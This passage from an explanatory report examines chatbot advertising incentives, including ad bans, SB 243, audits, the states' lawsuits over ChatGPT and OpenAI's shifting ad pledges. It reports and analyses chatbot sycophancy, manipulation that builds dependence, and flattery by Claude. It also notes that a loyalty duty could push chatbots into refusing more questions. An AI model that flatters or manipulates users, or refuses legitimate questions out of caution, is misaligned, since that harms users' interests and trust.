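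The European Union's ban became law in March 2024, but countries could exempt their own brokers until June 30, 2026. Germany, home to several large trading apps, used the exemption. The five months since then are too short to judge the effect on prices or app design, and no study of the results appears to have come out. Some brokers prepared well ahead. In late 2024, the German broker Scalable Capital helped launch a trading venue, the European Investor Exchange. A broker with a stake in the venue where its customers trade may still gain from extra orders, even if no outside firm pays for them.

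The United States has no comparable ban on chatbot ads, but Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts has proposed a bill to restrict them for minors. OpenAI already withholds ads from users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. For ChatGPT, such a law would therefore mainly make an existing company policy legally binding, which would matter if OpenAI later decided to change it.

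Anthropic says that Claude will carry no ads or sponsored links and that advertisers won't influence its answers. It has promised to explain its reasons if it ever revisits the decision. The pledge removes the usual motive for commercial persuasion but not the incentive to keep subscribers attached. Claude still flatters people who ask about relationships, according to Anthropic's own figures.

### Limits on particular features

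Regulators can also restrict what a company does to earn revenue without changing where that revenue comes from. Massachusetts did this when Robinhood agreed to stop using celebratory imagery in the state.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

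The three-hour reminder would miss most of the behaviour that worries critics. A teenager who chats for two hours every night and regrets it would never see one. An earlier draft of the bill addressed the problem more directly. It would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

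A bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 would go much further and ban AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Neither this bill nor Markey's appears to have become law.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) prohibits ads in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or reveal grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. The company earns no ad revenue directly from these conversations if it can recognize them, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) questions whether software can reliably identify sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The ban also doesn't cover subscriptions, which give a company more reason to encourage dependence.

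### Outside audits

Audits make it harder for a company to hide what it does to make money, though they don't change how much it makes. SEC examiners, for example, can demand a broker's internal records, and Robinhood stopped claiming that its prices matched its rivals' after examiners raised concerns.

Testing a chatbot for paid influence would be cheap. If a chatbot recommends a certain brand of mattress in 20% of answers when nobody pays, an auditor could check whether payment raises that rate. By the usual statistical standards, the auditor would need about 1,100 answers each from the paid and unpaid versions to detect a rise to 25%, or about 6,500 each to detect a rise to 22%. At half a cent an answer, the larger test would cost about $65 in computing. The auditor's main difficulty would be getting access to paid and unpaid versions that are otherwise identical.

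Such audits are still only proposals. The NYU center wants regulators to require regular audits and a separation between the teams that work on ads and those that work on making models serve users. *Advertising Will Change AI* (dfewer, 2026), published by the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, also recommends a public archive of ads and a strict technical separation between ads and answers.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI keeps its ad and answer systems separate enough that an ad outage doesn't delay a reply. But separate software wouldn't stop a manager from considering ad revenue when choosing which model version to release. An audit would also need to cover those decisions and the A/B tests behind them.

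On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on advertising and on how the company keeps users engaged, and investigators also want details about sycophancy, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

### The states' lawsuits

Ten states have sued OpenAI in 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida was first, in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14 with separate but coordinated suits, and Texas sued nine days later. (California's suit in November concerns safeguards in the development of advanced AI.)

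In the eight coordinated suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. Texas alleges that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

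In its complaint, Florida argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner in order to maximize engagement and subscription revenue, according to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. This theory doesn't depend on ads, so if it is correct, banning them would leave the problem in place.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

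The cases are at an early stage, and the allegations in the complaints have not been proven. The cases may be most valuable for the internal records they bring out, which could show why OpenAI made particular design decisions.

Even a large settlement might not change OpenAI's incentives much. States won $942 million from Meta using similar consumer-protection claims, and OpenAI takes in about that much in a week. A court order to change the product could matter more than the money. A company can also reduce its legal risk from suits over false safety claims by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

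### What OpenAI promised

In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and said combining it with AI was "uniquely unsettling". He also said ads "somewhat fundamentally misalign" a user's incentives with the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026.

Altman hadn't promised never to run ads. Total Retail notes that he said at the time he would do it if it were the only way to give everyone access to great services. According to Search Engine Journal, when OpenAI announced the ads, he said that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay. That is a good reason to look for more revenue, but it doesn't show that ads were the only option. His earlier remarks are best read as a preference against ads that he set aside when the company needed money.

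OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) made firmer commitments that ads would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and users would always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI also said it did not optimize for time spent and put trust ahead of revenue. The table compares some of its statements with what happened later.

| Earlier statement | Later position |
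| --- | --- |
| January: ads do not influence answers | Unchanged |
| January: no ads near health, mental health or politics during the test | Since April, medical, legal and financial advice is no longer blocked by default, though sensitive personal conversations are |
| February: no ads after ChatGPT generates an image | In October, OpenAI introduced ads that appear while it generates one |
| Early August: no ads for legal services | Licensed US professionals could advertise by the end of the month |

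OpenAI had limited the second and third statements to the test period, so changing them broke no promise. (The rule about images comes from help pages described by TechInformed.) The company has revised its ad policies seven times since March, but its February launch post still has the original wording on sensitive topics, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) pointed out in August. Someone who read only that post would misunderstand where ads can appear.

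The promise about time spent has also become less prominent. OpenAI's January post made it under the heading "long-term value". *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) has a section on the same subject, but the new text doesn't mention time spent or putting trust ahead of revenue. The post's closing list of what "will always remain true" covers independent answers, privacy and user control. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, and it may have just wanted a shorter post. Even if the company keeps the promise, it can still pursue daily visits, as it did in late 2025.

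OpenAI could also keep its promise about answers while letting advertisers persuade users through their own chatbots. The January post shows a user tapping an ad for holiday cottages and then asking the advertiser's chatbot about them. As Willison (2026) noted, the advertiser could presumably influence those answers as much as it liked. The user would know whose chatbot it was, but the conversation would look much like the one they had just left.

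*Advertising Will Change AI* criticizes OpenAI's principles for being in the present tense and not committing the company to anything in future, which is not entirely fair because OpenAI used the word "always" about several of them. The stronger criticism is that nobody outside the company can check or enforce most of them. Consumer-protection law gives them some force, because a state can sue over a promise that is false while the company is making it. The law is much less useful against a company that openly changes its policy before changing its behavior.

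### Zoë Hitzig's warning

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as ads came to ChatGPT, explaining why in a New York Times essay. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and didn't object to all advertising, but she worried because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, thinking it had no other agenda. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that advertising would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules later. She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies.

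OpenAI responds to such concerns by saying that its principles protect users and that early evidence supports this. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. In August it wrote that protecting trust "remains our North Star". It hasn't published the measurements behind its March claims.

Ten months after the launch, her warning looks partly right. OpenAI has loosened several rules on where ads can appear and who can buy them, but no published evidence shows it has broken its central promise about answers. The December memo that made revenue the company's "north star" is the kind of pressure she described. The memo doesn't mention changing the ad principles, and it was about the whole company, while the August statement was about advertising. Still, it is now harder to believe that OpenAI will always put trust before revenue.

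In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026), who has followed internet advertising since Google's early years, compares ChatGPT's modest first ads to Google's 25 years ago and Facebook's in 2012. He expects ChatGPT's ads to progress similarly and points out that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users.

### Would users leave?

Defenders of the companies can argue that users don't need enforceable promises because they can switch to a rival chatbot in a minute, and a reputation for biased advice would hurt a company that wants to sell subscriptions. After users complained, OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days and its teasers within weeks.

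Competition also delayed the ads. On December 2, 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" and postponed advertising and other projects to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land. This is good evidence that competition can make a company put quality ahead of immediate revenue, but the delay lasted only about ten weeks. Competition also doesn't always push a company toward what users would choose on reflection. Two months before the code red, it had led to the goal of more daily users.

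The ads don't appear to have driven many people away, since ChatGPT's weekly users have kept growing. Many of those users may not mind a labeled box under an answer. But the growth doesn't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without ads, and it is little evidence of what would happen if the company broke its promise.

A company's reputation protects users better against crude flattery than against subtle persuasion, because people can't leave a product over something they don't notice. Audits would strengthen this protection by giving users findings to react to. A rule that let people take their saved conversations and preferences to a rival would also strengthen it.

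### What restrictions would cost

Restrictions can remove things that users value. A ban on follow-up suggestions would stop teasers but also useful reminders. A ban on AI companions for minors would protect some teenagers but take a source of comfort from others. A company under a vague duty of loyalty to users might make its chatbot refuse more questions, because a refusal is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a bad answer.

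The main drawback of banning ads would be a smaller free service. By Kaiser and Schulze's figures, ads cover only about a fifth of what OpenAI spends on computing for free users. Without that income, the company would have to cut free use by about a fifth to keep its losses the same. That would be a nuisance for most people but a real loss for someone who relies on the free version for schoolwork. A ban would reduce the free service much more if ad revenue grew as OpenAI projects and the company spent much of it on free users. A moderate limit on ads would preserve some of that revenue, and it did better than a ban in some versions of Ji and colleagues' model.

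Hitzig suggested another way to pay for free access, a contribution from businesses that profit from using AI in place of paid labor. Altman similarly said in 2024 that OpenAI planned to have rich people pay so that others could use ChatGPT for free. This already happens to a large extent, since subscribers, business customers and investors pay for the four-fifths of free use that ads don't cover.
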